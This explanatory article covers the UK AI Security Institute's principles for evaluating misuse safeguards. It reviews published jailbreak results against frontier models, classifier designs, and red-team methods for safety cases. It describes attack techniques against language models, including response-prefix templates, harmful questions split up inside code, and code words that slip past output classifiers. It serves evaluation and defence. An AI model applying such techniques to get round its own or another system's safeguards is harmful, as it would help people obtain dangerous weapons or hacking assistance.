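# The UK AI Security Institute's Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards

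## What the guidance is and why it was written

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (the Principles) is a guidance paper published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It describes five steps for developers of advanced AI models to test the measures meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, and to decide whether those measures are good enough. A companion document, the *Template for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (the Template), turns the steps into a list of questions for the developer to answer.

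### Terms

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, usually large language models such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini series. In *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which also includes the user interface, the safety filters and the setting in which people use it. Developers can put safeguards in the model or elsewhere in the system, so a test of the model alone misses any safeguards outside it.

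Misuse here means a person deliberately using a model to cause harm. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, UK AISI said it focused on chemical and biological misuse and offensive hacking because harm in those areas could be especially large. Its tests have also covered other areas, including fraud and self-harm, and it designed the five steps to work for any kind of misuse.

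A misuse safeguard is a technical measure a developer uses to stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. Actions are included because many models now work as agents, operating software on a user's behalf. As a harmless example, suppose a library runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels but must never reveal the ending. The developer trains the underlying model to decline when a reader asks for the murderer's name, and this training is one safeguard. Another is a classifier, a separate model that reads each question and each draft reply and blocks any that would spoil the book. A reader then asks for revision notes on the last chapter, tells the chatbot to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help", and gets the name. The reader has found a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. If the same wording works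 for nearly every novel with only the title changed, it is a universal jailbreak. A red team is a group of people engaged to find jailbreaks so that the library can measure and fix the weaknesses.

This is close to current practice. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes its safety classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous uses. It considers universal jailbreaks the most worrying kind, and counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a domain. These are worrying because building a weapon or breaking into a network takes many questions, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak has to find it only once. Besides refusal training and classifiers, the safeguards in use include filtering the training data and controlling who gets access, both of which are covered in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme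 Misuse of AI*, a survey that the research organisation GovAI published in August 2026.

### The institute

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its mission, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI. It is not a regulator, and its guidance is not binding. The government did not make it responsible for deciding whether models are released, and said its tests would not certify any system as safe.

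That founding paper already contained much of the case for the Principles. The UK government wrote that developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard of quality or consistency, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It also wrote that the safeguards in use at the time could not prevent misuse by determined actors, who might break them or exploit poorly secured model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

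The institute published the Principles in February 2025 under its old name, and took its present name on 14 February. It was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided that department's functions among other departments, and responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's appointment as the institute's vice-chair that September. In October 2026 the description attached to UK AISI's home page still named the old department.

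### The safeguard tests of 2024

The institute had spent a year breaking safeguards by the time it wrote the Principles. In April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, it ran the first tests whose results it would publish, on models already available to the public. Its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published that May, covers five large language models, identified only by colour, and includes safeguard results for four of them.

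The testers asked each model harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set that sought information people would seldom need for an innocent purpose. They asked each question outright and then again using an attack, which either inserted the question into a fixed template or rewrote it in a few steps that another model could automate. They made one attack per model, tuned it on a small batch of questions and tested it on questions they had held back.

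The testers graded compliance, or whether the model went along with the request. They also wanted to know whether its answers were still correct, since an attack that breaks down a model's refusals can also make its answers worse, and a garbled answer is less dangerous. The harmful questions had no answer key that could be reported, so the testers used harmless questions on similar subjects and compared the model's performance with and without the attack.

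When the testers asked outright, most models complied with relatively few requests, though the one labelled Green complied with 28% of the private questions. Under attack, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts, and correctness on the harmless questions did not fall substantially. According to a summary by the trade outlet Data Phoenix, *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, compliance on the private questions was 8% to 28% without an attack and 56% to 100% after a single attacked attempt. The testers sent the attacks through the ordinary interface that any paying programmer can use. UK AISI called the attacks relatively basic, so a more skilled attacker would presumably have done at least as well.

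The next results came in November 2024, from a joint exercise with the institute's American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute and part of the standards agency NIST. The two had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. The UK institute used an attack it had tuned on the previous version of the model, from June, without adjusting it for the new one (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The new model complied with 77.8% of the HarmBench questions at the first attempt and with 97.8% within five. On a private set of questions about criminal activity, which the institute had developed in consultation with the Home Office, the figures were 71.8% and 85.3%. The attack did little damage to the model's abilities. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 60.6% to 60.1%.

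A second attack, a simple template, raised the model's compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4% when it was working as an agent with software tools. The American side graded replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of replies earned a 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half earned a 4 or a 5. The British side concluded that the safeguards it had tested "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions, and said this fitted earlier research on other companies' models.

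The other attacks make the comparison with the June version less clearly reassuring than the first attack alone might suggest. The first attack had worked on the June version almost every time. The table shows the share of harmful requests each version complied with, according to US AISI and UK AISI.

| Attack and question set | Attempts allowed | June 2024 version | October 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
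| Attack tuned on the June version, HarmBench | 1 | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| Same attack, criminal activity questions | 1 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Second public attack, HarmBench | 5 | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Third public attack, a different question set (exploratory) | 20 | 53% | 19% |

The testers pointed out that an attack tuned on one model tends to do disproportionately well against that model. A lower figure on the next version may therefore mean only that the attack transferred poorly. The two attacks in the lower rows moved in opposite directions, so a developer could have reported a decline by publishing only the third row or a large improvement by publishing only the last. A single percentage is very weak evidence of how well a safeguard works when there is no agreement on which attacks to run, how many attempts to allow and what to report.

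There were other gaps. The exercise covered the safeguards built into the model, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* includes a reminder that providers have other means of preventing misuse. In their notes on future work the testers wanted attacks that better matched what real attackers do, an account of the time and knowledge it takes to construct a jailbreak, and monitoring of safeguards after release. Most of these wishes have some counterpart in the Principles. (The institute's later tests belong to another part of the story, but it has gone on finding vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, at far greater effort in some cases.)

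### The Principles and the Template

UK AISI said in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the post that accompanied the paper, that it had drawn on its experience with both of these exercises. It had also consulted frontier developers and other organisations that work on safeguards. It reasoned from machine learning, where clear problem statements and shared measures of progress have often sped up work, and hoped the same would happen with safeguards.

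The stated aim is to standardise how developers evaluate safeguards and how they present the results, whether to colleagues or to outside evaluators. Government staff did the testing in 2024, whereas under the Principles the developer runs the evaluation, and third parties either gather part of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The institute kept the Template light so that companies would use it, and said it expected to revise both documents as the field changed.

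The five steps are these:

1. **State the safeguard requirements.** The developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they must hold against and what assumptions it is making.
2. **Establish a safeguards plan.** The developer lists and describes the safeguards it intends to use, including those that block harmful behaviour, those that keep threat actors from getting access and those that keep the others effective over time.
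3. **Document evidence of sufficiency.** The developer collects evidence of how well the safeguards work, from red teams, existing test sets, automated attacks and other sources, and involves third parties in gathering or assessing it.
4. **Establish a plan for regular assessment.** The developer commits to testing the safeguards again after release, because new jailbreaks appear and testing methods improve.
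5. **Decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient.** The developer brings everything together in a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them, which the institute would like it to share with relevant third parties and publish, with redactions if necessary.

For the first step, the institute suggests that a developer derive its requirements from its own safety framework, commitments or usage policy. The guidance therefore doesn't set a common standard, and two companies could follow the procedure faithfully while holding their safeguards to quite different ones. It is still useful because outside readers can see which standard a company chose and check the evidence against it.

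In May 2025 the institute followed up with a worked example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which it introduced in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In the example, a hypothetical developer describes its safeguards as step 2 requires and then has a red team attack them.

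Standardisation has been slow. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. In October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, UK AISI still said only that it would help establish best practice with industry, which could later inform formal standards, and repeated that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

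### What the Principles leave out

The Principles do not cover security against model theft, which is an important omission. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it on private machines, where no classifier screens the questions and nobody can close the thief's account. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the thief can retrain the model to remove it. The government's founding paper had mentioned insecure weights and broken safeguards together. Because the Principles address only the safeguards, a developer could complete all five steps carefully and still be exposed to theft.

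The focus on misuse also excludes harm that a model might do on its own, without any user intending it, which the institute tests for separately. The institute treats measuring a model's dangerous capabilities as a different task from measuring its safeguards, although anyone deciding how strong the safeguards need to be will want both measurements.

### The American draft

The document most similar to the Principles is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, also known as NIST AI 800-1, which the US AI Safety Institute issued as a second public draft in January 2025. It is also voluntary, but much broader. Its seven objectives cover the whole life of a model: identifying possible misuse, planning for it, protecting the model from theft and other unauthorised access, measuring the risk, reducing it before release, monitoring and responding to misuse afterwards, and disclosing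 what the developer has done. The misuse it covers includes sexual abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It is written mainly for developers, but it also has advice for cloud providers, hosting platforms, app stores and others in the supply chain.

NIST offered less guidance on testing safeguards. It described safeguards as often brittle and acknowledged that few techniques existed for judging whether they would be adequate under real-world conditions. The Principles, published the following month, are an attempt to address that problem. A developer could sensibly use the NIST draft to organise its overall work on misuse and the Principles to evaluate its safeguards.

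NIST AI 800-1 appears never to have been finalized, though recent evidence is limited. The first draft dates from July 2024, and NIST took comments on the second until 15 March 2025. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still describes it as a draft, and as an active initiative as of August 2025.

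## Stating what the safeguards must prevent and listing the safeguards

UK AISI suggests turning a usage policy or a safety framework (a document that sets out which model capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them) into safeguard requirements through simple rewording. For example, a rule that users are not allowed to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to do so.

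If someone writes ransomware with the model, that person has broken the usage policy, but the policy itself has not failed. Once the policy is reworded as a requirement, the same event means the requirement was not met, because the safeguards were supposed to prevent it. A red team can therefore test whether the safeguards meet the requirement, which is not possible with a usage policy that the developer can only enforce.

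The institute calls it "valuable" to name the threat actors and assumptions as well, which seems too mild a word. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, so no developer can meet a requirement to stop "users" in general.

### The developer in the example safety case

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a hypothetical developer offers access to an AI assistant that it runs on its own computers. The developer has tested the assistant for dangerous capabilities and found that, without safeguards, it would give real help to someone attempting large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to rely on safeguards, because it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It aims to reduce the risk to roughly what a less capable model would pose without safeguards.

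The developer first converts the verbal risk levels in its safety framework, such as "high", into quantities, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. The risk must stay below a threshold, T. Specialists then narrow the harm from a broad category to a particular route, for example from offensive hacking to writing a computer virus. They must do this before they can write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker on that route would need to ask.

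The threat actor is a novice, defined as one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. This budget also limits what the red team may spend when acting as the novice, including on jailbreaks from black markets. A misuse attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, so the developer does not count would-be attackers who spend less time than that.

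The two-week minimum is an assumption as well as a definition, because the developer's calculations assume that no novice can succeed faster. *An Example Safety Case* states that some of its modelling assumptions are false, and recommends making them conservative so that any error overstates the risk. It doesn't specify the harm, but parts of its argument refer to developing pathogens, for which a two-week minimum is plausible. The minimum may fit hacking less well. The paper acknowledges that this kind of argument is difficult to justify when an attacker can do significant harm with few requests.

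The developer also has to argue that the assistant adds to the risk only by helping novices along this one route. That would be hard to argue for some models released since. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. The company worries about sophisticated actors who know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A developer with these concerns needs a second requirement whose threat actor is an expert team with a state budget, because evidence that novices fail to get past the safeguards is very weak evidence that such a team would fail.

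### Which requests the requirement covers

Even with the attacker settled, "malicious cyberattacks" is a poor description of what to block. Security staff attack their own employers' systems to find the weak points, and they use many of the same techniques as criminals. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of where it draws the line for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. There are four categories:

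- Prohibited uses offer far more to attackers than to defenders. They include developing malware, deploying ransomware, stealing data and sabotaging power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses are dangerous but also part of a security professional's normal work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic expects to block these too until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
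- Low-risk dual uses lean towards defence. Examples are scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses include secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. The classifiers are not meant to block them.

The blocking in the last two categories comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also lists topics the cyber classifiers don't cover, such as scams without malware and cheating in video games, so a tester who gets the model to write a romance scam may have found a problem, but not a failure of the cyber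 safeguards.

What one entry on the list covers changes over time. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to allow the discovery of those they can. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have given attackers something new, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because scanners already detect the flaw. A requirement like this needs a rule for updating its baseline. Otherwise, two competent testers could look at the same output in different months and disagree about whether the safeguards had failed.

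### A weak requirement and a repaired one

The table compares the bare cyber requirement with a fuller version, which combines the novice from the example safety case with some of Anthropic's categories. The fuller version is only an illustration, and a real developer would have to defend each entry.

| Part | Weak requirement | Repaired requirement | What the weak version spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
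| Harm | "Malicious cyberattacks" | Developing or improving malware, and writing exploits. Scams without malware and repairs to known flaws are outside it. | Testers choose their own requests, so nobody can compare their results. |
| Threat actor | "Users" | One person with little or no hacking experience and less than $30,000 | The developer can hire a weak red team and still report a pass. |
| Effort | Not stated | An attempt lasting more than two weeks | The red team can stop after an afternoon. |
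| Assumptions | None stated | The attacker uses the developer's own service, has no specially approved account and needs answers to many questions. | Circumstances change after release and nobody notices that the evidence has expired. |
| Pass mark | "Prevent" | The model adds less than a stated sum to expected yearly damage. | A single jailbreak refutes the requirement, or else nobody can say how many would. |

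The assumptions are probably the easiest part to neglect, because a developer can leave them out without making any of its measurements wrong. Suppose thorough tests show that a novice would need weeks to get past a developer's safeguards, and the developer gives itself a month after release to repair any new weakness. This may be reasonable if an attack takes months to prepare. But if someone who acquires a universal jailbreak could do large-scale harm within a few days, a month is too slow, as *An Example Safety Case* acknowledges. The developer would then be wrong to conclude that the deployment is safe, even though its test results were accurate. A reviewer could catch the mistake only if the developer had written down how long it thought an attack would take.

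A precise requirement can still be the wrong one. The repaired version would let a developer ignore organised criminals entirely, and its two-week minimum could exclude the attacks that are easiest to carry out. But because the requirement is precise, a critic can see these problems and object before testing begins.

### Listing the safeguards

UK AISI has names for the three classes of safeguard in a step 2 plan: system safeguards block harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep threat actors out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working. The hypothetical developer has six safeguards, and under the institute's definitions they would fall out roughly like this:

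| Safeguard | What the hypothetical developer does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the assistant to follow written principles that forbid help with the harm | System |
| Input and output classifiers | Screens every request, then screens the reply together with the request, and blocks and logs anything harmful | System |
| Identity checks | Makes users prove who they are, for example through the US government's sign-in service login.gov | Access |
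| Bans and reports | Suspends, warns and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and has staff report the worst cases to the authorities | Access |
| Jailbreak bounty | Pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might spend | Maintenance |
| Patching | Adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data of the assistant and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours | Maintenance |

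Several of these safeguards do little on their own. A ban has little effect on someone who can open a new account in a minute, so its strength depends on the identity checks. The developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, which it learns of from its classifiers' logs, the bounty and posts on the internet. A plan that explains these connections gives the tester a better idea of where to attack than a bare list would.

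The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorts safeguards by how they work and is fairly open about their limits. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But vaccine research may need the same material, and a model can sometimes work out the missing knowledge from harmless material, or a user can supply it in the prompt. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, and further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo the refusals. The institute classes data filtering, refusal training and classifiers as system safeguards. The Forum also includes measures that help the rest of society defend itself, such as sharing information with governments. These don't clearly fit any of the institute's three classes, because they reduce the damage from misuse without making the model harder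 to misuse.

Access safeguards address a problem that screening content cannot solve. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. An attacker can split a dangerous question about viruses into several that a biology student might ask. Any rule about content will therefore block some legitimate users and let some attackers through. A model can try to guess the user's purpose from the conversation, but the user may have lied.

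Wybitul proposes using the two kinds of safeguard together. A classifier would sort each reply into a risk category, and the system would release replies in high-risk categories only to people whose institution had confirmed their affiliation. Everyday requests would need no check, and the system would refuse clearly harmful ones whoever asked. The proposal is conceptual and has no experiments, and it leaves open how to verify people without invading their privacy or excluding researchers at less well-known institutions. Anthropic now has a similar programme, which verifies life science professionals and gives them access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. An evaluator may therefore have to assess two sets of safeguards on one model, and an attacker who gets a verified account faces only the weaker set.

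### What the developer may keep back

UK AISI accepts that a developer need not share every detail of its safeguards with everyone involved, because some are commercially sensitive. Its summary of step 2 does not specify which ones. Developers may also withhold details for security. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) left out certain details of their method to protect the system, but they described its architecture to the people they had invited to attack it. This seems sensible, since an outside reader needs to know that a safeguard exists and what it is for, while the exact thresholds and training examples can go only to those who have to test the safeguard.

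Evaluators should be wary of safeguards whose existence is concealed, because a safeguard that works only while nobody knows about it may stop working soon after release. If it also isn't on the list given to the red team, no one will have tested how well it works once people know about it. In June 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a statement in which Anthropic apologised for launching Fable 5 with some safeguards that users could not see. The company explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible ones had let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It now called this the wrong trade-off and promised to show users every time the system switched a flagged request to another model.

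### How a classifier safeguard works

Of the six safeguards in the example, classifiers have perhaps the most detailed public record, largely because of Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues described its first version in January 2025. They built it in the following steps:

1. They wrote a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons the harmful list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list included explaining high-school chemistry.
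2. They had a language model write requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. They used a model with no training to refuse, since an ordinary one would have declined.
3. They multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks.
4. They added a large pool of harmless material from outside contractors, to teach the classifier what normal use looks like.
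5. They trained two classifiers on all this, one for what the user sends and one for what the model writes back.

The input classifier evaluates the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier's task is harder because users expect to see a reply as the model writes it. At every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't undo a stop, so later in training the researchers scored the classifier on its highest estimate so far rather than only its latest. This trained it to give high estimates only when it was confident.

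The threshold determines how much harmful and harmless content the classifier blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. A block rate means little without the false refusal rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

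Sharma and colleagues' prototype classifiers withstood a large bounty programme, but they refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made them useless as a product. The team then built an improved version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used techniques kept out of the training data. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding the classifiers raised this to 95%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed rose by 23.7%.

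These figures are often reported together with the bounty, but they belong to a different system. Participants in the bounty programme attacked only the prototype, not the version that refused much less. The 0.38-point rise amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would have had a worse experience than the average suggests.

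### The successor

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their tests had shown that attackers could exploit the gap between the two classifiers. One method scattered the pieces of a harmful question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Another had the model write in code words, so that its response gave advice about "food flavorings" and an output classifier could not detect that the term meant a chemical ingredient.

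The new design closes the gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request that led to it. This classifier needs a larger model for the output, so it used about 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce the compute, the researchers added a less compute-intensive classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can raise false alarms fairly often without the user noticing, because a false alarm only triggers a second check.

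In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe rather than a separate model. As a language model processes each token, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It adds little computation because the model has already done nearly all of it. In an example with openly available models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

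Training the probe was more complicated. The training labels apply to a whole exchange, so a harmful conversation with an innocent opening would teach the probe that the opening was harmful. To address this, the researchers first averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger it. They then weighted each position in the text in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score at that position and τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on the highest scores. An innocent opening has a low score and so gets almost no weight, which lets the probe score it as harmless without penalty. In a harmless conversation, a sudden high score gets a lot of weight, and the training corrects it.

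When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, which is why the combination works better than either of them alone. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

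| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from an unguarded model. The counts are small. The improvement over the original pair appears to be real, but the difference between the last two rows depends on five discoveries compared with one, and the researchers had changed the questions and the payments along the way. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third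 design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of what the older classifiers cost. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model itself, based on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The company also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% with the system published in 2025 to 0.05% with the new one. Compared with the older design as rebuilt for the new study, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It covers everything the system flagged, so the share of traffic that was harmless but flagged may be lower still.

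None of these rates applies to a model with a wider constitution. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Another firm, Vals AI, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

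Anthropic then rewrote the biology constitution with advice from experts, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that these changes had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in its own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. A red team that gets a helpful answer from such a system therefore has to check which model wrote it.

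## Testing the safeguards with a red team

For step 3, UK AISI accepts red-team tests of all the safeguards together or of one component at a time. These tests usually carry more weight than the other kinds of evidence because red teamers can notice what the system blocked, change their approach and try again, as a real attacker would.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a red-team test in detail, and its appendix on red teams takes many of its recommendations from step 3 of the Principles. The paper's hypothetical developer needs a set of harmful requests, a red team, and a copy of the safeguards it plans to deploy. Each tester tries to get the assistant to fulfil as many of the requests as possible, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer uses these times to estimate the safeguard evasion cost, which is the time an attacker must spend defeating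 safeguards to get a given number of harmful requests fulfilled.

### The set of harmful requests

Specialists in the particular harm write the requests. The developer withholds the requests, and the procedure for writing them, from the team that builds the safeguards. If that team knew the requests, it could train a classifier to block those specifically, and the test would overstate how well the classifier handles other requests on the same subject.

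Outside evaluators have similar rules for their own tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses models for biological risks, does not share the solutions to its private tests with developers or let them train on any of the material. It reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't identify individual tasks and improve on them.

The requests should cover the whole route to harm. In the example safety case, the specialists write requests for each stage, in the proportions a real attacker would need. Where a category contains too many routes to cover, as with malware, they can choose tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to harmless work. If the red team can't get help with these, it probably can't get help with the others, although the developer must support that inference with experiments or expert judgement.

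Some questions are too dangerous to show to a red team, because a well-chosen question can reveal part of the answer. The developer can use milder substitutes, but it should show that it trained the safeguards as thoroughly on refusing the real requests as on refusing the substitutes. If it trained them more thoroughly on the substitutes, a good result is weak evidence that they will refuse the real requests.

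The choice of questions can greatly change the result. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's prototype classifiers with ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, more than 30 reports from participants contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. The same safeguards would have appeared much stronger if the developer had happened to pick the harder questions. The researchers recommend using questions that a malicious actor would need answered.

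*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of academic research on red teaming. It argues that researchers should prioritize realistic threat models and clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles. A developer following the Principles can use the requirement from step 1 as the specification.

### Recruiting and paying the testers

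The hypothetical developer recruits contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, and also members of the public through a bounty programme. Although the threat actor is a novice, the developer uses skilled people because it wants an upper bound on what a novice could do. If they need months to get past the safeguards, a novice will probably need at least as long. The developer also wants people with different backgrounds, since they try different things.

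The contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the amount of risk they demonstrate. Bounty participants earn money only for requests they get fulfilled. No contractor should own shares in the developer or gain from the model's release, because that would reward them for failing. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. This also makes the estimate more cautious, because the long, unproductive hours of weak testers would make the safeguards look harder to beat.

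Testers should have to avoid monitoring and account bans as well as refusals to earn the bonus. Otherwise, they may use conspicuous methods that would get a real attacker banned on the first day. A cap on payment can also distort the result. Sharma and colleagues paid for an answer once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and they acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with better incentives. A payment that kept rising with the quality of the answer would have given participants a reason to continue.

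### What the testers may use

Testers should have at least what a real attacker would have. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, they may send the assistant anything they like, combine parts of its answers from many conversations, spend the novice's budget, and use the internet and other AI models. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at release, the testers need that description beforehand.

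Testers may also take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest. Real attackers need answers in the order their project requires, so this rule overstates the risk. A more realistic test would give testers the requests in the expected order, but start them at different points. Another option is to sort the requests by stage and score each tester on the stage with the fewest successes. A tester with nine successes in planning and none in the next stage would then score zero.

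Developers have given government testers far more information and access than an ordinary attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), safeguard prototypes, architecture details, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed content policy. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores and had versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it. OpenAI gave UK AISI safeguard prototypes, model variants with certain guardrails removed and internal policy guidance. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits this kind of access with helping the institute's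 evaluations.

Extra access helps testers find weaknesses sooner, but it makes the time they took harder to interpret. If a team that can see classifier scores breaks the safeguards in three days, the developer learns that there is a weakness to repair, but not much about how long a novice would need to find it. It would be sensible to record which successes depended on privileged information and to separate them from the rest when estimating how much effort evasion takes. Otherwise the estimate may be too cautious and burden the developer without making anyone safer, which the example safety case compares to crying wolf.

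### Grading the answers

The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer is no help and 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. Suppose the library's chatbot, without safeguards, covers ten points about a novel's ending, such as the murderer's name and motive. If a tester gets an answer that covers four of them, the grade is 0.4.

Sharma and colleagues automated this in the following way:

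1. They collected answers to each question from a model with no training to refuse.
2. They used these answers to make a rubric, a list of the key information that a good answer would contain.
3. A language model compared each answer from a participant with the rubric and gave it a score.
4. They divided this score by the average score of the unguarded answers.

For example, if the unguarded answers scored 8 points on average and a participant's answer scored 6, the result would be 0.75. A result of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

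Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, and the comparison with an unguarded model takes this into account. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect for two attacks on the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly without an attack, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A novice would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. But a developer shouldn't count on this effect as a safeguard, because it varied a lot between the two attacks and another attack may do less damage.

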